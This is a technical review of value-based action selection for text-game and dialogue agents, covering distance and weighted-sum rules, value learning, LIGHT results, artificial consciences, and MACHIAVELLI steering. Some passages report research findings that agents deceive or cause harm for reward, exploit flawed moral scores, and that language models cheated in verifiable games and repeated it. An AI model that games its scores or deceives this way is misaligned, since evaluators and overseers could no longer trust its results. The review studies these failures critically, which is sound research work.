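Both calculations above depend on the persona's scores being accurate, but the value model learned from short descriptions of situations, not people. Suppose the servant's persona included "I forgot how to be happy", which the model scored low on all ten values. His target would move towards the negative end of every value, and both the distance rule and the dot product would be more likely to select replies that harm all ten. But his unhappiness is weak evidence of what he cares about, and he may long for pleasure more than most people do.

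Even sensible negative scores cause trouble. Schwartz's values are all desirable goals, and a person who ranks stimulation last would usually still rather have some than none. Consider a fourth candidate, D, in which the servant fetches the sceptre and sings on the way, with scores of 0.5 for conformity and 0.2 for stimulation. D is as obedient as A and more stimulating. Both rules still pick A, by distance (0.14 against 0.61, where smaller is better) and by dot product (0.42 against 0.22), because the persona's −0.4 for stimulation rewards A's low stimulation score. If the servant's priorities were non-negative weights, say 0.8 for conformity and 0.2 for stimulation, D would win by 0.44 to 0.34.

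*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) restricts its model so that an agent may be indifferent to a value but never prefers to see it harmed.

Some centred survey scores are also negative, but with a milder meaning. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) multiply centred priorities by each value's relevance to the user's question. A negative priority there means that the user ranks the value below their own average, but a dot product would still reward harm to that value.

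Centring does have one large advantage for the dot product. The numbers in a centred profile add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all ten of a candidate's scores leaves the dot product unchanged. This is useful with a value model that tends to score a sentence alike on every value, for instance by lowering all ten scores equally when the sentence is gloomy. The drawback is that an act that helps all ten values equally gets the same score, zero, as one that harms them all equally. Non-negative weights can distinguish those two acts, but they also make the result depend on the sentence's general tone. The distance rule is affected by tone too, because a uniform shift in a candidate's scores changes its distance from the persona.

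A survey profile and a candidate's scores are also on different scales. Subtracting a candidate's security score of −0.3 from Ben's 4 out of 6 for security is meaningless until someone decides how the two scales correspond. A dot product avoids this problem because multiplying all of Ben's centred priorities by a positive constant doesn't change the choice. The candidates' scores for different values must still be comparable with one another.

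### Irrelevant and overlapping values

If the servant remarks on the weather, both of his scores in the two-value example should be 0, so the remark's distance from the persona is √(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.72. An act that is as obedient and unexciting as the scale allows scores 1 and −1, and its distance is √(0.16 + 0.36), also 0.72. The distance rule therefore ranks small talk equal to the fullest possible expression of the servant's priorities. The dot product ranks them much more sensibly, with 0 for the remark and 1 for the act.

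With a single value, an act that scores 1 is closer to the persona than an irrelevant remark only if the persona scores above 0.5. Characters with mild personas will therefore tend to choose replies that have nothing to do with their values.

The relevant values also change with the setting. *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, gives the example of someone who generally puts freedom before safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. Psychological research reviewed in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) likewise finds that the values active when someone makes a choice best predict that choice. A fixed persona can't express such changes, and the distance rule always weights all ten values equally.

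If a value is irrelevant to every candidate and the model always scores it exactly 0, it adds the same amount to every squared distance and doesn't affect the choice. In practice the scores fluctuate, so if two values are at stake and eight are not, small errors on the eight can together outweigh a real difference on the two. Such errors also affect the dot product, but it multiplies each one by the value's priority, so errors on values the character hardly cares about have little effect. A separate model that first classifies values as relevant or irrelevant, like the one Borenstein and colleagues trained for Reddit, could be used to set the irrelevant scores to zero before either calculation.

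Overlap between values distorts both rules in a different way. Conformity, tradition and security are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, and obeying a king may serve all three for much the same reason. A sum over ten values counts that reason three times, while hedonism counts only once.

Xu and Davenport criticise the straight-line distance on related grounds. It assumes that all features matter equally and that they don't interact, whereas a shopper's favourite material for a 50-dollar shoe may not be the favourite at 200 dollars. They replace it with a Mahalanobis distance,

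√( (p − a)ᵀ M (p − a) )

in which the matrix M says how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. Their method learns both M and the ideal point from a user's answers to questions of the form "do you prefer this item or that one?"

When dimensions overlap, a common choice for M is the inverse of their covariance matrix. Take two values with equal variance, scaled to 1, and a correlation of 0.8. If a candidate misses the persona by d in the same direction on both, the squared distance is about 1.1d², compared with 2d² under the straight-line rule. This removes most of the double counting. But if the candidate misses by d in opposite directions, for example too high on tradition and too low on conformity, the squared distance is 10d². The formula gives such combinations a large weight because they are rare among correlated values. When they come from a value model that confuses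 neighbouring values, they are mostly noise, and the correction would make the agent's choices worse.

### Actions the agent can't or shouldn't take

A servant can't give away a crown he isn't carrying, however highly he ranks benevolence. Qiu and colleagues account for such limits by writing the utility as u(a | c), where c stands for the constraints of the situation. Their program keeps a graph of the game world whose links record, among other things, who is carrying what. When the king gives the servant the sceptre, the program replaces the link between king and sceptre with one between servant and sceptre. It then removes every action that involves an object out of the character's reach.

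Keeping physical limits out of the value formula is clearly right. Otherwise a very appealing but impossible action could win on its scores.

The shortlist of three candidates is a looser constraint, since it reflects which continuations the first model rates as plausible. Once a candidate is on the list, only its distance from the persona counts. Suppose the first model gives a very high probability to the servant fetching the sceptre and one per cent to the third candidate. The third candidate still wins if its distance is slightly smaller, even though the difference may be an error in the value model. Adding the first model's score (or its logarithm) to the value score would take these probabilities into account, but would require deciding how much weight to give each score.

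The shortlist also makes the choice between rules less important. The dot product's weakness is that it favors extreme candidates, but a model trained on ordinary play is unlikely to put one, such as a vow of lifelong service, among its top three. An agent that wrote its own candidates from scratch, or searched thousands for the highest score, would not have this filter.

### Weighted sums and strict rankings

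Economists and decision theorists would probably start with a weighted sum,

U(a) = Σ_v w_v g_v(a)

where g_v(a) is the gain that the action brings for value v, and the weights w_v are non-negative and add up to 1. It is a dot product in which the priorities can't be negative. Measuring gains from some baseline, such as doing nothing, makes no difference to the choice, because the baseline lowers or raises every candidate's total equally.

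A weighted sum lets a large gain on a minor value make up for a small loss on a major one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A short route through the congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. A motorway route takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel, and scores −2.1 for efficiency and −1.2 for sustainability. With weights of 2 and 1, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though the city route scores better on efficiency.

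The result depends on the units, as the paper points out, so "twice as important" has no definite meaning until the two scales are fixed. If the driver measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2, the totals would be −9.2 and −9.6, and the city route would win.

ValueNet scores every value from −1 to +1, but the scores may not be comparable across values. The model gives moderate scores when it can't tell sentences apart, so its scores should vary much less for power than for conformity, which it predicts far better. Suppose a greedy servant, with a weight of 0.7 on power and 0.3 on conformity, is told to fetch a sceptre but could steal it instead. If stealing it scores +0.1 for power and −0.7 for conformity, and fetching it scores −0.1 and +0.7, the weighted totals are −0.14 for stealing and +0.14 for fetching. He obeys, even though power matters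 more than twice as much to him as conformity. Rescaling each value's scores to the same spread would nominally restore his priorities, but it would also magnify the errors in the power score sevenfold.

Strict ranking uses no weights. The agent compares candidates on its most important value and consults the next value only to break a tie. This is also called lexicographic choice, because dictionaries order words the same way. The rule needs only the order of a person's values, which is easier to get from a persona or a survey than exact weights, and the scores for different values can be in different units. In the example with the king, a servant who puts conformity first would choose C.

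With continuous scores, however, exact ties almost never happen, so a difference of 0.01 in conformity would decide the choice and the other nine values would play no part. Treating small differences as ties would give the other values a role, but it can make preferences cyclic. Suppose that differences below 0.2 count as ties, and that three candidates score 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20 for conformity and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for benevolence. The second beats the first on benevolence, the third beats the second on benevolence, and the first beats the third on conformity, so none of them is best.

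The table below compares how the rules respond to changes that shouldn't affect a good choice, and whether they allow trade-offs.

| Rule | All the persona's scores or weights grow by the same factor | All candidates' scores for one value rise by the same amount | One value's scale is stretched | A big gain on a minor value can outweigh a small loss on a major one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | Choice can change | Choice can change | Choice can change | Yes, but only up to the target |
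| Largest dot product or weighted sum | No change | No change | Choice can change | Yes |
| Most important value first | No change | No change | No change | No |

For an agent that acts for a user, the weighted sum seems the best default. It allows trade-offs between values, as people do. The table lists one sensitivity for this rule, to the scale of each value, but a designer can test and correct that.

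### Learning what values mean and how people weigh them

Someone still has to supply the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat learning how a particular person weighs the values as the second half of a problem they call value system learning. The first half is to learn each value's grounding, a function that scores actions or outcomes by what the value means in a given setting. ValueNet's model does the first half. Qiu and colleagues also use it for the second, which causes the trouble with the unhappy servant.

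To learn the meanings, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons between pairs of action sequences. For each pair, the program receives a number y that says how much better the first sequence serves the value:

y = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Here A and B are the true scores of the two sequences. Equal scores give y = 0.5, and a lead of 1 for the first gives about 0.73. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these numbers. Unlike ValueNet's three labels, the comparisons show how much the scores differ. They determine the scores only up to a constant, since adding 5 to both A and B leaves y unchanged. Adding a constant does not change how options rank by weighted sum, but it can change how they rank by distance from a fixed target, so an agent that uses the distance rule would need more information than these comparisons provide.

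They learn the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour serves those goals about as well as possible. The program tries a set of weights, works out how someone with those weights would act, compares this with the observed behaviour, and adjusts the weights.

The tests used simulated agents whose true weights were known. In one test, firefighters had to balance professional caution against saving as many lives as possible, and the method recovered every weight to within about 0.002. The other test used a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai and drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned to choose the same routes as the drivers but sometimes got their weights wrong. For a driver with true weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also tend to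 save fuel, so the driver's routes weren't enough to determine which of the two the driver cared about.

Neighbouring Schwartz values should cause the same difficulty. If obeying the king always serves both tradition and conformity, watching the servant obey can't show how much weight the servant gives each. Wrong weights do no harm while the two values favour the same action, but they lead to wrong choices when the values conflict, as when the king orders the servant to break an old custom.

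These tests favour the method in other ways too. The simulated agents really did maximise a weighted sum, and the program had access to their full decision policies, whereas a real application would have only a sample of people's actions. The framework also assumes that everyone in a society understands each value in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, since fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. The modest agreement among ValueNet's workers suggests that people often lack such a consensus about everyday situations.

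A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea from individuals to groups. Each simulated person compares pairs of action sequences, once overall and once for each value. The program learns one shared meaning for each value and clusters people who weight the values similarly. It relies on comparisons because watching people act may show only which option they like best. If someone always picks the first of three options, an observer learns nothing about how they would rank the other two. An agent that re-ranks a shortlist needs that information, because its user's favorite option may not be on the list.

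Real people's choices are harder to interpret than those of simulated drivers. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used a consultation in which 1,376 people advised a Dutch municipality on energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six options and could explain their choices in writing. The simplest method they compared starts from a table showing which of five values are relevant to each option. It measures a value's importance to a person by adding up the points that person gave to the options for which the value is relevant.

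For someone who gave the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points, this produces 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for nature and landscape, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination. Cost-effectiveness gets 100 for every participant, however they divide their points, because the table marks it as relevant to all six options, so this score is not evidence of people's priorities. The same problem can occur in any value model, since a mistake about what an action means for a value leads to a mistake about how much the person cares about that value.

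Liscio and colleagues therefore gave the written reasons precedence over the choices. If a participant supports an option and mentions only nature, the method can stop counting that option as evidence for values the participant left out. Two human evaluators read the choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where the evaluators agreed, the method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. Reasons alone did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from them. This gives some support to taking priorities from what people write, as a persona does, though these participants were explaining particular decisions and a persona is a general description.

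The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. Their kappa was 0.25, about half that of ValueNet's workers, who judged what a sentence means for a value. Even for human readers, then, working out how a person weighs two values seems harder than working out what an action means for one of them.

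## Evidence from text games

Qiu and colleagues tested the distance rule in LIGHT, the fantasy text game in which the servant meets his king. They measured how often an agent predicted what a human player did next. Re-ranking by values raised the agent's accuracy on physical actions by about two percentage points, but the experiment doesn't show that the improvement came from values. Other researchers have given learned moral scores to agents that play through long games. Some of their experiments include controls that the LIGHT experiment lacks, but the scores represent norms that apply to everyone, so they can't show whether an agent follows one person's priorities.

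### A game with recorded human choices

Researchers at Facebook AI Research built LIGHT, a fantasy text adventure game, and paid crowdworkers to write almost everything in it, including 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters (Urbanek, Fan et al., 2019, *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*). Each character has a persona of three to five sentences. The thief, for example, lives in a tent in the woods and steals food from the townspeople and coal from the blacksmith.

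Pairs of workers then played two characters who meet in one location, and produced 10,777 conversations. On each turn, a player writes a line of dialogue and can also choose a physical action (such as get, give, steal or hit) or one of 22 gestures called emotes (such as frown or wave).

These records serve as a prediction test. A program receives the persona, the setting and the conversation so far, and must pick the player's actual next line from 20 candidates, 19 of which come from elsewhere in the data. For emotes it chooses among all 22, and for physical actions among those the game allows at that moment. Choosing an action at random is right about 12 per cent of the time, which suggests roughly eight options on a typical turn.

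The "seen" test set has 3,227 physical actions in the same world as the training data. The "unseen" test set has 1,880, from six kinds of location that the training data leaves out, such as frozen tundra and a city in the clouds. Human judges who took the same test on a sample of turns chose the right action 62.0 per cent of the time in seen settings and 71.9 per cent in unseen ones. Evidently, players often had more than one sensible choice.

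### The servant's turn

The servant example appears to come from a scene that Urbanek and colleagues published, in which a king hands his sceptre to a servant and tells the servant to polish it.

Qiu and colleagues' agent first converts the written setting into its graph of who is carrying what. The graph represents what the character believes, and each link has a strength between −1 and 1. Physical actions change the links by fixed rules, but speech doesn't fit such rules. For example, the king's remark that his crown jewels seem loose affects what the servant may do next without moving any object. A recurrent neural network therefore adjusts the graph after every utterance, using a running summary that it revises with each new line.

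The actions that the graph rules out form the action mask. In the published example, the "carrying" link between the servant and the crown is very weak, so the mask excludes giving the crown to anyone.

A scoring network then rates the candidates. One part encodes the graph, and BERT encodes the conversation and each candidate. An attention layer combines the graph with the conversation, giving more weight to the parts of each that relate to the other. A final layer scores every candidate, and the mask removes the impossible ones.

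The value model then re-ranks the top three candidates by their distance from the persona. For the servant's persona, which includes the line "I do what I am told without question", the model gives its highest scores to conformity, tradition and security. The agent carries out the top-ranked candidate and updates the graph when the king responds.

The human who played the servant was harder to predict. The player put the sceptre in a small bucket, protested that a servant wasn't qualified to check the crown, and then had the servant drop the crown because a bearskin rug startled him. An agent that held on to the crown would arguably have been truer to the persona, but its answer would have counted as wrong on LIGHT. The test also accepts only one answer, even when several actions would suit an obedient servant equally well. Accuracy on LIGHT therefore measures how well a program predicts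 what particular players did, and their characters' values were only one influence on that.

### What the value step added

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions as Qiu and colleagues added each part. The random, word-overlap and human figures come from Urbanek and colleagues.

| Method | Actions, seen | Actions, unseen | Dialogue, seen | Dialogue, unseen | Emotes, seen | Emotes, unseen |
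|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.2 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Word overlap with the context | 20.6 | 20.5 | 23.7 | 21.8 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| BERT, reading context and candidate together | 50.7 | 51.8 | 74.9 | 69.7 | 25.8 | 28.6 |
| Agent with graph | 53.5 | 54.3 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 26.1 | 29.5 |
| Agent with graph and mask | 54.5 | 55.4 | 78.5 | 72.3 | 26.1 | 29.4 |
| Agent with graph, mask and value re-ranking | 56.4 | 57.5 | 78.8 | 72.6 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
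| Humans, on a sample | 62.0 | 71.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 27.0 | 34.4 |

On actions, the full agent beats the BERT baseline by 5.7 points in both kinds of setting, and the value step accounts for about a third of that lead. The agent's real lead is probably somewhat larger, because BERT chose only among actions that the game allowed, while Qiu and colleagues also gave their agent impossible ones. This difference doesn't affect the estimate for the value step, because the agent had the same candidates with and without it.

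Qiu and colleagues report no error bars, but the size of the test sets allows a rough estimate. Gains of 1.9 and 2.1 points correspond to about 61 and 39 more correct actions. Re-ranking corrects some predictions and spoils others. If b is the share it corrects and c the share it spoils, the gain is b − c, and its standard error over n test actions is

√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

The paper doesn't give b and c separately, so the table below uses three possible values for their sum. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals in percentage points.

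| Share of predictions that re-ranking corrects or spoils | Seen (gain of 1.9) | Unseen (gain of 2.1) | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 to 3.0 | 0.7 to 3.5 | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| 20% | 0.4 to 3.4 | 0.1 to 4.1 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| 30% | 0.0 to 3.8 | −0.4 to 4.6 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

The gain on actions is therefore probably not due to chance in which turns ended up in the test sets. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, though, because turns from the same conversation are similar and a second training run might give different results.

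The other gains are much weaker evidence. The 0.3-point gain on dialogue in seen settings is about 40 lines out of 13,272. If re-ranking corrected or spoiled even 5 per cent of the lines, the margin of error would be about 0.4 points. On emotes, the value step added nothing in seen settings and about nine correct predictions out of 1,301 in unseen ones.

### Whether the gain comes from values

Qiu and colleagues describe the last step as if only the distance from the persona mattered once a candidate has reached the top three, but the results make this hard to believe. Choosing at random among three candidates would pick the player's real action at most a third of the time (slightly more if the mask sometimes leaves fewer than three). If the real action were among the top three on 85 per cent of turns, the value model would have to pick it on two thirds of those turns to reach 56.4 per cent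 overall. It would also have to do this without seeing the conversation, since it reads only the persona and the candidate.

The dialogue figures are even harder to explain this way. Even if the top three always included the right line, the value model would need to identify it 79 per cent of the time from a few sentences about the character. More likely, the program added the value score to the first model's score, or used the value score only when the first model scored the leading candidates almost equally. Either method would also explain why accuracy on emotes in seen settings stayed at exactly 26.1. The paper gives no formula for combining the two scores and doesn't link to code that would show how it was done.

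On either reading, the value scores contain some information about what players do, but it may reflect similar subject matter rather than values. The same network scores the persona and the candidate, so two texts about similar things are likely to get similar scores on all ten values, and hence a small distance. The thief's persona mentions stealing coal, so the action "steal coal" would be close to it for that reason alone. Urbanek and colleagues found that adding the persona's text to the conversation raised a BERT model's accuracy on actions from 39.4 to 41.0 per cent on their validation set. That is nearly as much as the value step added, and the model had no training on values. However, the agent of Qiu and colleagues already had the persona in its graph, so its value step must have contributed something beyond the presence of that text.

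The distance rule could also help for a reason unrelated to the persona. It penalises candidates with strong scores, and violent or dishonest actions probably get the strongest scores. If most players spend most turns picking things up and handing them over, a re-ranker that ranks hitting and stealing lower will improve the predictions for every character.

Three simple controls could separate these explanations, but Qiu and colleagues report none of them. The first would give each character someone else's persona and test whether the gain disappears. If the gain remained, the re-ranker would just be favouring actions that are common for everyone. The second would replace the value model with a measure of word overlap between the persona and the candidate action. The third, and best, would use personas that keep the topic but reverse the values, for instance by turning the thief into a guard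 who catches people stealing coal.

The nearest thing to a persona swap in LIGHT comes from a different method. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Story Shaping*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They gave each agent a short story about how a character goes about a task, and converted the story into facts such as "you drink coffee". The reward at each step was

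r′ = r + α·r_s + β·r_e

where r is the game's own score, r_s is a bonus for each new fact in the agent's picture of the world that also appears in the story, and r_e is a bonus for exploring. The constants α and β set the size of the bonuses.

Peng and colleagues wrote stories for a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum. Raters read the name of a persona and two records of play, one by an agent trained on that persona's story and one by an agent trained on another's. They matched the persona to the right agent 58 per cent of the time for the thief, 63 for the adventurer, 65 for the bum and 73 for the thug. Between 12 and 24 per cent of answers were wrong, depending on the persona, and the rest were "can't tell". The stories changed how the agents played, but all the agents still reached the goal of the game.

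This shows that changing the persona can change an agent's conduct in ways that people recognise. But the stories spell out what the character does, so the agent doesn't need to work out how a thief's priorities apply in a new situation. A rater can also recognise a thief because it steals, without considering what it cares about.

### Moral scores during play

LIGHT's test scores one turn at a time, and a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next turn. When an agent plays a game itself, an early theft may let it open a door many moves later. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built a test of such play from 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Trained students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally significant event. Each mark records whether the act is good or bad, whether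 it affects the player's character or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3.

The games often reward immoral actions. In walkthroughs that experts wrote to reach the maximum score quickly, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were annotated as immoral.

The agents in these experiments use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward from each action. If c is the situation and a the action, this estimate is Q(c, a). A small language model proposes actions, and the agent tends to choose those with high estimates. Hendrycks and colleagues added an "artificial conscience" that changes the estimate to

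Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ·1[f(a) > τ]

The function f(a) is a learned score for how immoral the action is, and the bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. γ is set to 10. If breaking a window has an estimated value of 4 and waiting has an estimated value of 1, flagging the window-breaking lowers its value to −6, and the agent will almost certainly wait. Researchers call this policy shaping because it changes how the agent chooses actions without changing the game's rewards. Reward shaping instead subtracts a penalty from the reward after the agent has acted.

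The score f comes from a RoBERTa model trained on everyday moral judgements. The model was right on only 63.4 per cent of a hard test set, but it still made a difference. In the table, immorality is the total seriousness of harmful acts towards others in one episode of play, and progress is the percentage of the remaining points the agent obtained.

| Method | Source of the moral judgement | Immorality | Progress |
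|---|---|---|---|
| No conscience | None | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Policy shaping without a threshold | Learned score | 2.42 | 3.08 |
| Reward shaping | Learned score | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Policy shaping with a threshold | Learned score | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Reward shaping | The game's annotations | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Policy shaping | The game's annotations | 0.13 | 3.52 |

Policy shaping with the learned score reduced immorality by 39 per cent with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text reports a 64 per cent reduction, apparently calculated relative to the lower figure (3.13 is about 65 per cent more than 1.90). The text also reports improvements in 23 of the 25 games, while the paper's table shows 22.

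The threshold matters for value models too. Without it, the agent subtracted a penalty proportional to the raw score, so every small error in the score affected its choices, and it did worse on both morality and progress. The distance rule in LIGHT uses raw scores on ten values at once, with no threshold to filter out small errors.

None of this takes personal priorities into account. The conscience would stop LIGHT's thief from stealing just as it would stop the king. Hendrycks and colleagues marked an act if it is significant under any of several ethical traditions, and labelled it bad if it has bad aspects, even where a good reason might outweigh them. In a later check, reported in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers read 210 of the marked events, each with the 15 turns before it. They agreed on whether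 the act was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, but on all three parts of the label only 24 per cent of the time, so even a shared moral standard is hard to apply consistently once readers know the context.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also built an agent called GALAD, which moves the moral judgement to an earlier stage. They trained the language model that proposes actions on records of other text games, and gave less weight to examples that a moral model considered bad:

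L = λ·(1 − P(bad | c, a))·L_seq

L_seq is the usual training loss for reproducing the recorded action a in situation c, P(bad | c, a) is the moral model's estimate of the probability that the action is bad, and λ is a constant. If the estimate is 0.9, the example counts a tenth as much as a harmless one, so the model seldom learns to suggest such actions. The moral model was Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 million judgements. Its training data includes Social Chemistry, the source of ValueNet's sentences. Delphi was too slow to consult at every step of play, and this design uses it only before play begins.

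GALAD's harm score was 1.26, against 1.48 for the policy-shaping agent of Hendrycks and colleagues, and its progress was 3.76 per cent against 3.39. That is 15 per cent less harm. The 25 per cent in the paper's abstract refers to harm per unit of progress. (These harm scores ignore seriousness, so they don't match those in the table above.)

A control experiment reversed the moral score, so that GALAD learned to favour the actions Delphi rated as bad. Harm rose from 1.26 to 2.20, and progress fell slightly to 3.49. The direction of the moral score therefore affected what the agent did, which the LIGHT experiment did not establish for its value scores. A policy-shaping agent trained on the same records without Delphi's weighting scored 2.16 for harm, almost as high as the reversed agent, so the recorded human play evidently contained a lot of harm already.

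Re-ranking can't add options to the shortlist, so training the model that proposes candidates would be a natural complement. Replacing P(bad) in GALAD's loss with a measure of how poorly an action fits a character's values could adapt the loss to a persona, but the model would then need new training for each new character.

### Steering in both directions

Alexander Pan and colleagues published a larger test, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It has 134 text games in which the player chooses from a menu, with labels for deception, killing, stealing and other harms. According to *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained only for reward achieved the most and behaved worst, and GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between success and ethical conduct.

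Pan and colleagues used a conscience much like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which the agent has during training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, left the trained agent as it was and changed its choices only during play, a method they call test-time policy shaping. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm and mixed its preferences with the agent's:

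π(a) = (1 − α)·P_agent(a) + α·P_attribute(a)

P_agent is the probability that the trained agent gives to action a. P_attribute is high for actions that the classifier labels free of the harm, or for harmful ones if the designer flips the sign. The agent plays as trained when α is 0, and the classifier alone determines its actions when α is 1. α therefore makes explicit how much P_attribute counts relative to P_agent. The LIGHT paper leaves this weighting unclear.

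Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on ten games, scaling scores so that random play equals 100. The table shows results with α at 0.8. Each row comes from an agent steered only on that row's behaviour.

| Behaviour | No steering | Steered to reduce it | Steered to increase it | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 142 | 71 | 159 | 0.91 |
| Killing | 162 | 74 | 144 | 0.93 |
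| Manipulation | 167 | 75 | 140 | 0.90 |
| Stealing | 134 | 88 | 137 | 0.92 |
| Spying | 130 | 81 | 134 | 0.93 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 103 | 102 | 0.67 |

Comparing the two steered columns is a much better test than comparing either with the unsteered agent, because they share the same agent, games and weight and differ only in sign. When the sign flips, deception more than doubles and killing nearly doubles. Unfairness doesn't change, and its classifier is by far the worst of the six. The agent's behavior therefore follows the score where the score is reasonably accurate.

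The same columns weaken one of the paper's main conclusions. Mujtaba and colleagues report that steering with α at 0.5 reduced total violations by 62 points. But with α at 0.8, total violations fell from 162 to 96 when they steered agents away from harm, and to 110 when they steered them towards it, so most of the drop happened whichever way they steered. This is probably because mixing in any second set of preferences disrupts what the agent has learned, so it plays more like the random agent and reaches fewer situations where it can do harm.

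The points support this explanation. The unsteered agent earned 29.7 per cent of the available points. With α at only 0.2, it earned 19.2 per cent when steered away from harm and 19.3 per cent when steered towards it. Because the loss was nearly the same in both directions, it can't be mainly due to more ethical behaviour, although Mujtaba and colleagues describe it as a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour. The agent that had a conscience during training earned 27.7 per cent of the points and reduced violations to 106. That is the better result for overall conduct, but the method requires retraining whenever the norms change. Steering during play does better on the particular harm it targets. With α at 0.5, it reduced deception to 79, compared with 98 for the agent with the trained conscience.

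With ten games, all these averages are uncertain. The unsteered agent's deception score of 142 has a standard deviation of 139 across games.

This method comes closer than the artificial conscience to a personal value profile, because a designer can set each behaviour separately, for example to create a character that lies freely but refuses to kill. Mujtaba and colleagues tried pairs of behaviours with equal weights and found that the results varied a lot, partly because the behaviours interact. In the games, lying is often the alternative to violence, so an agent that avoids killing tends to deceive more. An agent with ten Schwartz values faces many such conflicts, and equal weights would ignore its priorities among those values.

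### Stronger players and imperfect scores

A conscience reduced the progress of the 2021 and 2022 agents only slightly, but these agents made little progress to begin with, obtaining less than 4 per cent of the points available in the Infocom games. An agent that gets further will meet puzzles it can solve only by doing something annotated as wrong. The expert walkthroughs that finish the games have an immorality score of 14.12, more than four times that of the agent without a conscience.

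Large language models play much better. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) ran them on the same 25 games for up to 500 steps and measured the share of essential milestones they reached. GPT-5 reached 37.8 per cent without hints and 70.0 per cent with the games' official hint booklets. The harm scores add up over more steps than in 2021, so they can be compared between models but not with the earlier scores. Without hints, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 made almost the same progress (31.2 and 30.9 per cent), but their harm scores were 30.4 and 18.7, so equally capable players can differ considerably in how much harm they do. None of these models had a moral score added.

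Capable agents are also better able to exploit errors in a score. The conscience of Hendrycks and colleagues scores only the action, in the form "I take the lamp", and not the situation, so its score can't depend on whose lamp it is. An agent that plays thousands of episodes under such a score can come to rely on harmful actions that sound innocent, because they still earn reward without being penalized. Policy shaping left an immorality score of 1.90 with the learned score and 0.13 with the true annotations. The difference shows how much harm the errors let through, but not whether the agent exploited them more often as it trained.

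False alarms are also a problem. The killing classifier in MACHIAVELLI finds 94 per cent of the killings, but its F1 of 0.20 implies that only about one in nine of the actions it flags involves killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because missing a killing is worse than avoiding a harmless action. The two errors are closer in seriousness when an agent has to follow a value profile. It will portray a dutiful character badly if it either treats harmless actions as disobedient or misses real disobedience.

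*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested whether five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, would cheat to raise their scores in text games where cheating could be detected automatically. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't end it. When models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had cheated once tended to do it again. A written persona is also an instruction, so telling an agent that it is honest may not keep it honest when dishonesty would raise its score.

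Re-ranking in LIGHT largely avoids this danger. The model that proposes candidates learned from human play and gets no reward for high value scores, so it isn't trained to find actions that the value model misjudges. The value model's errors still lead to wrong choices among the candidates.

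## Dialogue agents trained with value scores

In LIGHT, the value model only reorders replies that another model has proposed. Value scores can also serve as a training reward, which teaches the model that writes the replies to produce high-scoring ones. The agent is then not limited to a shortlist, but training also pushes it towards replies that the value model scores too highly. Qiu and colleagues tried this kind of training in the 2022 paper that introduced ValueNet, and they also used the scores to help a program recognise emotions. Results on the standard measures improved in both experiments, but those measures provide little evidence of whether an agent's replies follow its values.

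### A reward for matching the persona

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 1,155 personas for *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). Each persona has at least five short sentences, such as "I am very shy" and "I have four children". Other workers each received a random persona and chatted in pairs, producing the 10,907 conversations in the PERSONA-CHAT dataset. A program must predict one speaker's next reply from that speaker's persona and the conversation so far.

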